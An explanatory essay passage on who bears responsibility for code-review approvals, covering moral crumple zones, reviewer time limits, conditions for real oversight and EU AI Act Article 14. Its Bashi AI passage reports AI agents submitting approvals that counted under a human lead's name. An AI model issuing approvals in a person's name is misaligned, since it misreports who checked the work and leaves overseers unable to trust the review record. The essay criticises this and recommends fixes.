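If an approval mainly serves to attach a person's name to a change, that person may be blamed for something they could not have prevented. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had limited control over the system, which protects the system's reputation and its makers.

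In the illustrative model of reading speed, a reviewer with an hour for a 4,000-line change would catch about 5% of the defects. If a defect they missed causes an outage, the record shows their approval but not the deadline. It would be fair to hold them responsible for approving code they falsely said they had read, or for ignoring a problem they noticed. The low detection rate is the responsibility of whoever set the deadline, allowed a change of that size and decided that one approval was enough.

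Responsibility for an approval also requires the power to refuse it. Mitchell and colleagues say that overseers need the expertise to judge the work, should not benefit from its approval, and should not have productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. If these conditions are not met, a reviewer can reasonably put that on record, and a manager who then insists on an approval takes over much of the responsibility.

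An approval record has to show what the person decided. Of the 71 merges at Bashi AI that rested on agent-submitted approvals, 43 had reached the company's production environment by the end of the study, and Manji expects that an auditor would attribute those approvals to the technical lead. Manji recommends giving agents separate accounts, counting only people's approvals, and stating what an approval asserts. One of the company's engineers took approval to mean having validated the review agents' findings and accepted the change without having read every line, which is something an engineer can honestly vouch for.

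The EU AI Act takes a similar view of oversight, but only for high-risk AI systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias. High-risk systems include those used for hiring and credit scoring, but not normally coding agents. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for some of them, to 2 August 2028.
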